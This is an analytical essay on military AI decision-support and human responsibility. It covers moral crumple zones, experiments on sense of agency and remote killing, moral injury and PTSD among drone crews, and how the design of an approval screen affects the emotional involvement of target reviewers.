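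Commanders may also find it harder to share blame with software than with a human adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice from an AI or a person. They punished them about equally whichever the source, but held those who had followed an AI more responsible than those who had followed a person. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis and might not hold up.

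### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which a human operator with little control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Devitt's main example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The software kept reclassifying her, labelling her a bicycle 2.6 seconds before the collision and "other" at 1.5 seconds, and it sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because they distracted its test drivers, and had replaced two-person crews with a single operator. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been using her phone, but not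 Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The operator was partly to blame, since she could probably have avoided the collision by watching the road. But researchers have known since their studies of naval radar operators in the Second World War that people's attention drifts during long monitoring, and Uber could have planned for it. A person in a moral crumple zone can therefore be partly at fault, and the injustice is that she carries nearly all the blame for a failure that had several causes.

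Devitt's military example fits less well. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, including a general, so the blame reached beyond the aircrew. Médecins Sans Frontières asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible, but never got an answer.

Better records may not prevent this kind of scapegoating. Palantir has advertised its defence software as keeping a secure digital record of what operators and AI do. Such a record would help investigators reconstruct a strike, but *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A log may show that Christo's analyst clicked "confirm" but not that the translator was missing and the commander was impatient. That would make the analyst easier to blame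 without showing whether the blame was deserved.

### Devitt's "cooked" soldiers

Armies often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge what they are doing. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom an army has put into a decision system that gives them little chance to act well, and who then take the blame or blame themselves. She thinks AI can protect civilians, for example by detecting people near a target, but she worries about systems that present fluent, confident recommendations to people who have neither the time nor the knowledge to question them.

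A military AI system can make soldiers feel so little responsibility that they stop thinking about whether a strike is right, or so much that they blame themselves for decisions that a whole organisation made. Devitt wants soldiers to be morally engaged without suffering lasting harm, but leaves each country to decide how closely soldiers should experience the humanity of their targets.

To find out where responsibility gets lost, she adds questions to the critical decision method, a technique in which an interviewer takes someone step by step through a decision they have made. The questions cover three subjects:

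- **Responsibility:** At which points did you feel responsible, and at which did you not? When exactly did the feeling stop? How did you work out who, or what system, was responsible?
- **Agency and autonomy:** When did you feel free to apply your own considerations, and when did you not?
- **Capability:** When did you feel capable of making the decision? Which skills, knowledge and abilities did you have for it?

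For each subject, the interviewer also asks which features of the process affected the feeling. Christo's analyst might say that they felt responsible while reading the intercepted message but no longer did once the score of seven appeared. If several analysts said this, the army would have a reason to ask for their judgement before showing them the score.

The questions are best asked in training, before a strike goes wrong. Afterwards, an analyst facing discipline has a reason to say that they never felt free to refuse, and one who feels guilty may remember having more choice than they did. An army that wants honest answers will also have to keep those answers from the people who decide on punishment.

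### How psychologists measure the sense of agency

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. They can ask people about it, but people who know they ought to feel responsible may say they do. Many experiments therefore use people's perception of time as an indirect measure. A participant presses a key, a tone sounds a fraction of a second later, and the participant estimates the delay. People usually give a shorter estimate when they chose to move than when something else made them move, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and interpret shorter estimates as a stronger sense of agency.

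The measure also works outside simple key-pressing tasks. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012), participants supervised a simulated aircraft, and the perceived shortening of the delay between action and outcome varied with how much the autopilot did. But the psychologist Marc Buehner has found that people also perceive shorter delays when a machine causes the outcome, so the effect may partly reflect a belief about causes rather than a feeling of control. Feeling that one caused a tone is also very different from feeling morally responsible for a death.

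The measure is also hard to use in a real targeting cell. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) note in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* that it stops working when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action. An analyst may approve a target hours before the strike.

### Orders, robots and computers

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, asked women in groups of three to take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents. In one condition, the agent decided and the commander only watched. In the other, the commander decided, the agent obeyed, and both earned the money.

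Agents estimated an average delay of 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders estimated 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched. On this measure, commanders did not gain the sense of agency that agents lost. Yet commanders said they felt highly responsible. Caspar and colleagues suggest that they may have said this because they knew what they were supposed to feel. Alternatively, the timing measure may depend on moving one's own hand, since the commanders gave their orders by speaking. Participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as agents in this experiment but fewer in the next one, so giving orders did not consistently make them crueller.

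The 2022 study added a robot, a simple button-pressing machine. In its second experiment, 48 participants either decided whether to order a shock or passed on the experimenter's order. A person or the robot then carried out the decision.

| Study | Role | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Acted freely | 89% |
| 2018 | Gave orders to a person | 82% |
| 2018 | Followed orders | 41% |
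| 2022 | Gave orders to a robot | 86% |
| 2022 | Gave orders to a person | 76% |
| 2022 | Passed on someone else's order | 56% |

People felt more responsible when a robot carried out their order, probably because no other person was there to share the responsibility. But they ordered almost the same number of shocks, about 22 or 23 out of 60, whether a robot or a person would deliver them. Their time estimates did not differ significantly between the three roles.

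This is evidence against the idea that machines always dilute responsibility. But the robot only carried out commands, whereas Maven recommends what to do. Christo's analyst, who confirms a rating and sends it up the chain, resembles the participants who passed on an order more than those who commanded the robot.

Military experience may also matter. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar shock experiment with 38 junior officer cadets and 39 civilian students. The civilians showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed orders, but the cadets showed no significant difference. In a second experiment, junior cadets and privates also showed no significant difference, while senior cadets, like the civilians, showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely.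 Caspar and colleagues see this as a sign that officer training might restore the sense of agency.

That conclusion is tentative, because the researchers compared different people at different stages of training instead of following the same cadets through it. In the free-choice condition, senior cadets differed significantly from privates but not from junior cadets. Because the researchers adjusted each person's estimates for that person's own average, the results can show that freedom of choice made less difference to the junior cadets, but they are weak evidence that those cadets felt less agency overall. They also don't show that soldiers don't feel responsible for what they do.

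People who instruct a computer can judge that they caused an outcome without feeling agency over it. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants pressed a key, then a computer voice said "left" or "right" and a game character moved that way to gain or lose points. A timing measure indicated that participants felt agency over the voice but not over the character's movement. Yet they mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction themselves, and that they hadn't when the computer had chosen it at random.

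The timing result shows less agency over the movement than over the voice, but it can't establish that there was none. Didion and colleagues analysed the errors that remained after a statistical correction for the length of each delay, and such errors average out to about zero. If participants underestimated one interval on this scale, they had to overestimate the other. The judgements are more useful for understanding targeting. A commander who tells a system to "find more targets" has specified much less than one who names a building, and may find it easier to believe that the resulting deaths were the system's doing.

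### Do people who feel less responsible oversee worse?

Someone who feels responsible for a decision has a motive to check it. In Caspar and colleagues' robot study, participants who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks (r = −0.39), so felt responsibility statistically accounted for about 15% of the variation. But the causation could run the other way, because people who have ordered many shocks may prefer to think that they weren't responsible. The study also measured reluctance to hurt someone for money, which is different from being good at finding errors in a target file.

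People seem to behave worse when a machine lets them avoid an explicit choice. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* describes experiments in which participants could earn more by having an AI misreport dice rolls, without having to tell it to lie. About half stayed honest when they instructed the AI through examples, but only 12% to 16% did when they could give it a general goal. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave less to the other person, and those who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. People who normally care more about others were also more likely to involve it, perhaps because they find it more uncomfortable to make a selfish choice themselves. If so, an army can't solve the problem just by recruiting conscientious people.

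In a laboratory study published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This supports holding overseers accountable for accuracy rather than speed. But it doesn't show that feeling responsible reduced the bias, since people who expect to be questioned may check more carefully simply to avoid embarrassment.

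*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real oversight. Its 274 participants monitored a delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system left six, four, two or only one of the actions available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also chose faster and, in the first nine emergencies, more accurately.

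The greater accuracy doesn't mean that feeling less responsible is harmless. In those nine rounds, the single available action was always the right one, so participants only had to accept it. The experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation, because the last round had no right answer. The participants were also civilians with no special training, and they rated their responsibility only once, after the crash.

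Feeling in control isn't enough to protect people from following bad advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, participants who used an AI's reasoning to settle moral dilemmas treated it as a guide to the "correct" answer but did not feel they had given up their agency. An analyst could likewise let the software make a decision and still feel fully responsible for it.

An army can weaken oversight by adding reviewers if sharing responsibility makes each one less careful. Suppose that one reviewer working alone catches 60% of wrong recommendations. A second reviewer joins, and each relaxes because the other is also checking, so each catches only 30%. If their errors are independent, together they catch 51%, so more mistakes get through than with one reviewer working alone.

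In Faas and colleagues' experiment, people with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six. This is encouraging for designers who want to remove dangerous options, but an army could easily exploit it by adding a second button that no analyst has the time or authority to press. Analysts might then feel responsible for strikes they could not have stopped, and investigators would have a record of their choices.

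## Emotional distance before a strike and moral injury after it

An operator can feel responsible for a strike and still feel very little about the person it will kill. But some drone crews suffer badly, even though critics of drones often expect detachment from people who kill through a screen, in no danger and far from the body. In *Drone crews and moral engagement* (Lee, 2017), a British pilot of the Reaper, a large armed drone, describes following one man for weeks. The crew learned when he ate, when he drove to the mosque and how he played with his children. After the strike they stayed overhead while his wife and children received the body, and saw someone "sob so hard their body is convulsing".

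Distance can make killing easier and still leave some of the killers with moral injury. This seems odd largely because people use the word "distance" for several things.

### Physical distance, emotional distance and moral disengagement

Emotional distance is how remote a decision-maker feels from the people a decision will harm, regardless of the physical distance between them. The Reaper pilot was far from the family but felt close to them. A soldier who throws a grenade into a dark room may be ten metres from people he has never seen and feels nothing about.

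Moral disengagement is a kind of reasoning. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term for the ways in which people switch off the self-blame that would normally stop them from doing harm. Bandura (2017), in *Disengaging morality from robotic war*, applies eight of them to drones:

- **About the act:** a worthy purpose justifies it, a comparison with something worse makes it look mild, or harmless-sounding language disguises it. In the American drone programme, a suspect's file was a "baseball card" and a successful strike a "jackpot".
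- **About responsibility:** people shift it to their superiors, or spread it among so many colleagues that nobody feels any.
- **About the effects:** people ignore, minimise or dispute the harm.
- **About the victims:** people regard them as less than human, or blame them for what happened.

Emotional distance and moral disengagement can occur separately. A guard can stand next to a prisoner, hear him cry, and still reason that he is vermin. An analyst who approves a name on a list may feel no distress about it and so need no excuse.

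Some of the reasoning on Bandura's list can also be correct, since a strike may prevent more deaths than it causes. One British sensor operator, who guides the missile to its target, told Lee that Islamic State was "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because it murdered gay men and enslaved Yazidi women. Lee considers such comparisons legitimate. As with the dread and anger of the commander facing the rocket launcher, a useful test is whether the reasoning would change with the facts. An operator who thinks a strike is justified because a man is burying a bomb should change his mind if he learns that the man is repairing a drain. But he is almost certain to miss such a mistake if he assumes that anyone near a target must be an enemy.

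### Killing ladybirds by video link

Researchers can't ask volunteers to kill people, so Katz, McManus and colleagues asked students to kill ladybirds instead (*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, 2026). They told 219 students in California that the experiment was a test of a machine that crushed the insects for purposes such as making dye. Two students left when they heard this, and two more left after seeing how the machine worked. Each remaining student had ten ladybirds on a conveyor belt and had to kill at least two, but could kill as many more as they liked.

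About half the students sat two feet from the machine. The others watched and listened to it over a video link from another room. The machine only made a noise, and no ladybirds died. Ten students suspected this, so the researchers excluded them and analysed the other 205.

| | Same room | Video link | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion, on a nine-point scale | 5.91 | 5.06 | Yes |
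| Felt distance, on a nine-point scale | 4.17 | 5.12 | Yes |
| Ladybirds killed beyond the required two | 4.37 | 4.96 | No |

The score for negative emotion combined how upset and troubled the students were with how little they had enjoyed the task. Because Katz and colleagues assigned students to the rooms at random, the difference in scores is good evidence that the video link made killing feel less bad. The result for killing itself is inconclusive, because an experiment with about 100 students in each group would detect a difference as small as the one observed only about a quarter of the time.

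Katz and colleagues also report an indirect effect of remoteness on killing, through emotion. Students on the video link scored 0.85 points lower on negative emotion, and each additional point of negative emotion went with 0.71 fewer ladybirds killed. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.6 more ladybirds killed, which is nearly the whole difference between the groups. This effect was significant although the overall difference was not, which can happen because the students' emotions predicted how many they killed much better than their location did.

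This doesn't prove that weaker emotion led the remote students to kill more. Students were randomly assigned to rooms, which helps show that the room affected their emotions, but not that their emotions affected how many ladybirds they killed. They reported their feelings after they had finished, so someone who killed all ten may have played down the unpleasantness to avoid feeling cruel. An existing fondness for insects may have made some students both feel upset and stop early. The scale also included enjoyment, and people tend to continue with things they enjoy. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the order of events is unclear, and suggest that students probably felt bad before, during and after killing. A stronger experiment would measure emotion before the first ladybird, or change it independently of the room.

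To find out which feature of remoteness mattered, the researchers also asked whether students thought about the task more abstractly, saw more benefit in it, found it less vivid or felt further away. Only felt distance differed significantly between the groups, and it accounted for less than a third of the difference in emotion. One of the two questions used to measure it asked how far students felt from the machine, which for half of them really was in another room. Most of the video link's emotional effect therefore remains unexplained.

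An earlier experiment with the same machine found that remoteness had a significant effect on killing but not on negative emotion, the reverse of the 2026 result. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 students took part, and those on a video link killed more ladybirds than those in the same room as the machine. Half of the remote students believed that the machine was in the same building and half that it was across the country, but this made no significant difference, so the video link seems to have mattered more than the distance. The differences were in the same direction in both experiments, so remoteness may have a small effect on both killing and negative emotion, which studies of this size will sometimes miss.

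The researchers themselves say that both experiments are very different from war, and two differences are especially important here. The remote students could see and hear the ladybirds being crushed, so a live picture of a death isn't enough to make it feel close. But they knew nothing about any particular ladybird, whereas the Reaper crew had spent weeks learning about one man. The ladybirds were also all equally harmless, so even if closeness did make students kill fewer of them, the experiments can't show whether it would help an operator spare civilians in particular or just make the operator slower to fire at anyone.

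### Shooting at figures on a screen

Evidence about human targets is older or more artificial. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, people ordered to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks obeyed less often when the victim was closer. Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, looked for signs of the same reluctance in the brain. Thirty people played a computer game in which soldiers and civilians appeared in a desert, either about two metres away or far below, as if seen from the air. Half the players had orders to shoot the soldiers and spare the civilians. The other half saw the same figures and pressed the same button, but their task was only to spot the man in green.

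Electrodes on the scalp indicated that the players with orders to shoot were more alert when the figures were close. At close range, their alpha waves, a brain rhythm that usually weakens as people pay attention, were weaker before a figure appeared, and an early brain response to the figure was stronger. Players who were only spotting figures showed no such significant difference. Petras and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people are less morally engaged at a distance.

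The signal the researchers most wanted to test supports this less well. It comes slightly later and tends to be stronger when a person feels pulled towards two responses at once. It was stronger at close range in both groups, so it can't be attributed to reluctance to kill. One explanation is that the comparison failed, since everyone in the spotting group said afterwards that they had thought of the task as shooting. The experiment was also too small, with 15 people in each group when the researchers calculated that they needed 31.

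Even the clearer results show alertness, which may be unrelated to morality. Players with orders to shoot heard a gunshot and saw the soldier fall, and a body falling two metres away is more startling than one far below. Distance did not change how fast or how accurately anyone responded. The study slightly supports the idea that a distant view dulls people's reactions, but it provides almost no evidence on whether distance changes whom they shoot.

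### Weeks of watching

Drone crews often see much more of a target than fast-jet crews do. Seth Norrholm, a psychiatry researcher at Wayne State University, told Army Times that many follow their targets for weeks, months and sometimes years (*DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots*, 2026). Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, calls this a "paradox of distance" (Campbell, *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, 2026). He imagines an operator who watches a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children soccer in the evening. When the operator later takes part in killing him, the death is "up close and personal".

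Lee reached a similar view after interviewing 72 people in the British Reaper community and watching missile strikes as they happened. The crews worked under a policy of causing no civilian casualties, and they regularly refused to fire when civilians might die. Sometimes this meant watching friendly soldiers come under sniper fire without being able to help. Lee argues that the crews were distressed because they still cared about everyone on the screen. He offers this as a correction to Bandura, whose article describes drone pilots as switching their morality off at work and on again at home.

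In his reply, *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017), Bandura said that people at war can be morally engaged in the mission but disengaged from the killing it requires. One person could well be each at different moments. A pilot might concentrate on the laser and the countdown until the missile lands, then see the target's wife run out of the house. But the reply makes the theory hard to test, because a calm pilot would count as disengaged and a distressed one as someone whose disengagement had failed. Researchers would need a sign of disengagement other than calm. For example, they could count the euphemisms crews use and test whether crews who use more of them refuse fewer doubtful shots.

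Watching someone for a long time doesn't guarantee emotional closeness. The American trackers whom Renic and Schwarz describe eventually stopped using their target's name. Closeness may depend on what the crew is watching for. A crew that has to establish whether a man is a fighter needs to notice his children and his shopping, while one that only has to avoid losing him can treat him as a dot to keep centred on the screen. Lee's crews also had a strict policy on civilians and the authority to refuse, so their experience may not be typical of other crews.

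### Moral injury and fear-based trauma

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's moral beliefs. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a psychiatric diagnosis that requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. In soldiers, PTSD often begins with fear for their own lives. A soldier who has survived mortar attacks may throw himself to the ground when a door slams. A drone operator with a moral injury may not react to sudden noises at all, but be unable to stop asking whether he should have waited another minute before striking.

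*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, contrasts drone operators' symptoms with the traditional form of PTSD. In the traditional form, according to the review, sufferers watch their surroundings for threats, and memories return as fragments of sight, sound and smell. Drone operators more often watch themselves, going back over their decisions with guilt. If so, the usual treatment of gradually confronting a feared memory might help them less than therapy that examines whether their self-blame is justified. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the review doesn't cite a trial that compared the two treatments in drone crews.

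Both conditions can cause sleeplessness and emotional numbness, and a person can develop both from one event. A crew could also suffer a moral injury without having made a mistake. For example, a British crew who refused to fire and then watched a friendly soldier die might feel guilty about the soldier, but if they had fired, they might have felt guilty about a child.

Psychiatrists also disagree about whether people who only saw death on a screen can have PTSD. Xue and colleagues say that operators often don't meet the exposure requirement for a diagnosis, and Katz and colleagues note that the American diagnostic manual normally excludes events seen through electronic media. But the manual makes an exception for material seen at work, which covers drone crews, and a doctor who overlooked this exception would record too few cases.

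### How many drone crews are affected?

The largest study, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), found less PTSD among drone operators than among other soldiers. It used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. A survey for the US Air Force, *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), had 1,084 anonymous responses. The table shows both studies' results, with two figures from earlier research that Chappelle and colleagues used for comparison.

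| Group | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US Army drone operators | Diagnoses of PTSD | 3.26% |
| Other enlisted US soldiers | Diagnoses of PTSD | 6.87% |
| US Air Force drone operators | Symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD | 4.3% |
| US Air Force drone operators | Diagnosis and treatment in medical records | Under 1% |
| Troops returning from deployment | PTSD, measured in various ways | 10–18% |

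Nelson and colleagues estimated that the operators had a 34% lower risk of a diagnosis than other soldiers, after adjusting for differences such as age, test scores and time since deployment. They suggest that operators may get used to what they see on video, that the army may select resilient people for the job, or that operators may hide their symptoms because a diagnosis could stop them from working. The Air Force figures make the last explanation more credible, since over four times as many operators reported serious symptoms anonymously as had a diagnosis in their records. Some of that gap may be false alarms, though, because a questionnaire isn't a diagnosis.

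The comparison with ground troops is imprecise. Nearly 39% of the other soldiers in the army study had never deployed to combat, so the 6.87% isn't a rate for infantry. Estimates for troops who had seen combat range from under 8% to 18%, depending on whom researchers asked and how. The army used its drones mostly for reconnaissance, so many of its operators may never have killed anyone. Only 49% of the Air Force operators answered the survey. If those who didn't answer had symptoms twice as often as those who did, the overall rate would be about 6.5%, which is still below most estimates for combat troops.

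According to Army Times, Norrholm's 2023 review found that drone crews generally had more psychiatric symptoms than crews who fly in their aircraft. An earlier study, cited by Chappelle and colleagues, found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups. Norrholm's finding doesn't contradict the army study, because drone crews could easily be worse off than other aircrew and better off than infantry.

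Xue and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that PTSD is as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, and sometimes more common. The one rate they give for operators, 8.2%, is below the 10% to 18% they give for combat troops. They attribute the 8.2% to Nelson and colleagues, who reported 3.26%. They also cite that study for the claim that crews who carry out strikes have more guilt and burnout than crews who only watch. This is plausible, but Nelson and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of crew or measure guilt or burnout.

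The cause of the distress is uncertain too. Bandura cites a report that nearly half of drone operators were under high stress. The Air Force blamed their workload, but Bandura thinks the more likely cause was seeing the people they killed, especially women and children. Chappelle and colleagues found that operators were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD if they worked more than 50 hours a week or had been in the job for more than two years. This seems to favour the Air Force's explanation, although operators who work longer hours also watch more people die. The two factors together explained only about 3% of the variation, so most of the difference between operators had other causes.

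None of these rates measures moral injury. An operator could score low on a PTSD questionnaire and still believe he had done something unforgivable. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the final draft of the US Congress's bill would require the Pentagon to study moral injury in both groups, as well as PTSD, depression and burnout. Including analysts is sensible, because an analyst like Christo's may do as much to cause a death as the crew who fire.

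### Target lists, video and responsibility without control

AI can increase or reduce emotional distance, depending on what it shows and to whom. A target list increases it by showing data in place of the person. Christo's analyst sees a name, a score of seven, some translated posts and six phone calls. A reviewer with 20 seconds for each name, as in the accounts of Lavender, sees even less. Such a system also makes several of Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement easier to use. The reviewer can shift responsibility to the software, share it with everyone else in the chain, and describe a decision that will kill someone as confirming a rating.

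Long video surveillance lets a drone crew see the target as a person again. A crew who followed Christo for three weeks would see him cook, visit friends and deliver food. They might come to like him, but they would also learn that he was a civilian. Closeness and knowledge tend to develop together, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint of Lee's crews came from compassion and how much from knowing more. If an army uses software to summarise three weeks of video in a paragraph, it loses some of both, because nobody will have watched Christo make his deliveries, even if the summary mentions them.

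AI can also separate the person who approves a target from the people who see the strike. Suppose an analyst confirms Christo's rating from a file, and a drone crew carries out the strike an hour later. The analyst could have stopped it but had little reason to feel anything. The crew will see Christo die, and perhaps see his mother find him, but they had no part in identifying him and little time to question the identification. Compassion then arises mostly in the people least able to act on it. If software also assesses the damage, perhaps nobody will see his mother. That would spare the crew the sight, but it would remove one way an army finds out that it has killed the wrong man.

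Emotional distance can end suddenly, for example when an analyst who approved hundreds of names without much feeling reads in a newspaper a year later that one of them belonged to a schoolteacher. Xue and colleagues suggest that such distance weakens empathy at the time and strengthens guilt later, when people imagine those they killed. They offer no measurements, but the idea is worth testing, because surveys taken during an operator's service would miss guilt that came afterwards. Nelson and colleagues followed the soldiers in their study for about two and a half years on average, and say that later effects remain an open question.

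Kirkpatrick suggests that people could suffer moral injury from having too little agency, or from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". This differs from the moral crumple zone because operators blame themselves rather than being blamed by others. Jonathan Shay, the psychiatrist who popularised the term "moral injury", emphasised betrayal by those in authority. An analyst who has to approve a target every 20 seconds, and later learns that one was a school, may feel guilty about the children and betrayed by the commanders who set the pace.

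Having little control might also protect people. In the experiments by Caspar and colleagues, participants who followed orders felt much less responsible for the shocks than those who chose freely. An analyst who thinks the system decided may feel little distress afterwards. Which reaction is more common probably depends on whether people see their lack of control as an excuse at the time, and whether they still accept that excuse after they learn what happened.

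Nobody yet knows which effect is stronger. Kirkpatrick cautions that whether AI increases moral injury at all is still an open question, and says the military needs to test how different systems affect the people who use them. A useful study would compare analysts who work from AI-generated lists with analysts who build their own target files, ask both groups about guilt and betrayal as well as fear, and ask again some years after they leave.

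In September 2026, some chaplains serving with US Army Europe and Africa attended a conference on AI and the moral and spiritual effects of military missions. According to Campbell, the training covered how automated systems could leave troops less time to consider the moral consequences of what they do, and the feeling of detachment that can come from flying first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through a camera on the drone. This small conference shows that chaplains expect these problems, and they may be right, but it isn't evidence of how common the problems are.

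### Would it be better to spare operators this pain?

Most debate about drones concerns whether a strike is just towards the people it kills. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, adds that killing may also injure the person who does it, and that this affects whether drone violence is acceptable. The harm is real, and armies have a duty to reduce it. Distress can ruin an operator's life without helping anyone the strike hits. An army can also lose its most conscientious people if they are the ones who resign over it.

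A system that made killing painless for the killer would not be an improvement if it led to more killing, because the people on the ground have far more at stake. Yet it would seem to be one if we count the killer's pain as a moral harm. Xue and colleagues admit that researchers have studied drone operators much more than the civilians and soldiers who live under drones, so it is easy to give the operators' suffering too much weight.

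Sparing operators pain can be both a benefit and a loss, depending largely on when they would have felt it. Reluctance before a strike can save someone because it may lead the crew to look again, and British crews have refused shots. Distress after a strike comes too late to help the victim, though it may make the operator more careful next time or prompt an honest report. If an operator made every reasonable check, being unable to sleep a year later gives no one any further protection.

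Reluctance is also more valuable when it depends on who is in view. If it is stronger when a child appears and weaker when the man on the screen picks up a rifle, it helps an operator distinguish civilians from fighters. Reluctance that is equally strong towards everyone will spare some civilians but also leave friendly soldiers in danger, as Lee's crews found when they held their fire. No experiment has yet measured whether emotional closeness makes operators better at telling civilians from fighters. The ladybird studies couldn't measure this, and the brain-recording study found no difference in errors between the near and distant views, though its players only had to tell a green uniform from a T-shirt and jeans.

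The two kinds of feeling are also hard to separate. An operator who cares enough about a family to hesitate before firing will probably grieve if the missile kills them. One who has learned not to grieve may stop hesitating. An army that relies on its operators' consciences to protect civilians therefore asks them to risk their own health. That can be fair to ask of soldiers, who accept other risks for the sake of civilians, but only if the army treats moral injury as seriously as a physical wound and gives operators enough control to act on their hesitation.

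## Designing for the right degree of emotional involvement

An army that relies on its operators' consciences needs them to care enough to hesitate, but not so much that the work seriously harms them. In *Role of emotions in responsible military AI* (2023), van Diggelen, Metcalfe and colleagues argue that everyone in the decision-making chain, including developers and planners as well as the person who fires, needs an appropriate level of emotional involvement.

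Part of the reasoning is that emotions express what a person values, the view Wilson borrowed for her argument. Three of the same researchers explain why the whole chain matters in a companion chapter, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023). They cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war. They count any decision that affects human values as a moral decision, even if its effect comes much later or it leaves the matter to someone else. By that definition, the developer who set Christo's threshold at seven made a moral decision, so if people need emotions to make such decisions well, the developer needs some too.

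The last step is the weakest. Emotional involvement is useful mainly because it makes people look at things they might otherwise skip. A developer who calculated how many civilians a threshold of seven would misclassify did more for Christo, even if they felt nothing, than one who only felt uneasy.

### What level is appropriate?

The right degree of emotional involvement probably differs along the chain. In their chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise as it happens. People have more time to think when they exercise prior control, but less information about the situation than they would have in real time.

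One example comes from an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. Soldiers under fire already feel a lot, mostly fear, and people who decide at such moments often need help to think beyond their emotions. A planner who wrote rules for this situation a month earlier had time to consider both the families and the soldiers but may have felt little about either, so people who decide early usually need help to feel what is at stake.

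An army also needs a way to tell whether more emotional involvement has improved decisions. Suppose three reviewers each see the same 100 files, 10 of which name the wrong target.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets stopped (out of 10) | Right targets stopped (out of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Feels almost nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Feels equally reluctant about every file | 4 | 36 |
| Feels more reluctant when the file gives more reason for it | 7 | 9 |

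The second reviewer stops 40% of the wrong targets and 40% of the right ones, which is no better than choosing files at random. An army that measured emotional involvement by counting refusals would rank this reviewer highest, with 40 refusals to the third reviewer's 16. Emotional involvement is appropriate when it makes reviewers better at telling wrong targets from right ones, and when they can sustain it for months without harm.

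Van Diggelen and colleagues end with suggestions for designing and implementing what they call emotional support. To provide it, an army could try measures such as changes to screens, procedures, shifts and training. Much of the evidence about these measures comes from civilians doing quite different tasks.

### One approval screen in two versions

Suppose Christo has left the community centre and gone home, and the army is considering a strike on the house tonight. The reviewer could receive the same file in one of two forms.

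| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Target 212" | "Christo, 30" |
| Score | "7/10" | "7/10, the lowest score that counts as membership. The score does not consider who else is in the house." |
| Main evidence | "Launching soon" | "Launching soon (machine translation, not checked by a speaker of the dialect)" |
| Other people | "Expected civilian casualties: 3" | "His mother, about 60, and two children, about six and nine. Seen at 6 p.m. No sign that they have left." |
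| Danger of waiting | Not shown | "About 60 soldiers within rocket range. No launcher seen tonight. He usually stays home until 7 a.m." |
| Time | A countdown from three minutes | The time by which someone must decide, and why |
| Buttons | A large green "Approve" and a small grey "Reject" | "Approve", "Reject" and "Check first", all the same size |

With version A, the reviewer sees a score, a threat and a clock. The reviewer will probably feel hurried, somewhat afraid, and relieved that the score seems to settle the matter. The number three gives the reviewer little to picture, and the reviewer may also assume that the software has already weighed those three lives. Faas and colleagues found signs that participants in their drone study treated the AI as a moral agent, and they warn that overseers who do so may wrongly believe its recommendations include moral considerations.

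With version B, the reviewer may feel dread about the children and fear for the soldiers, and has a reason for each. The note about the translation gives any doubt a specific focus and helps reviewers calibrate their trust by showing which part of the file is weak. Because Christo is likely to stay home until morning, the reviewer has time to find someone who speaks the dialect.

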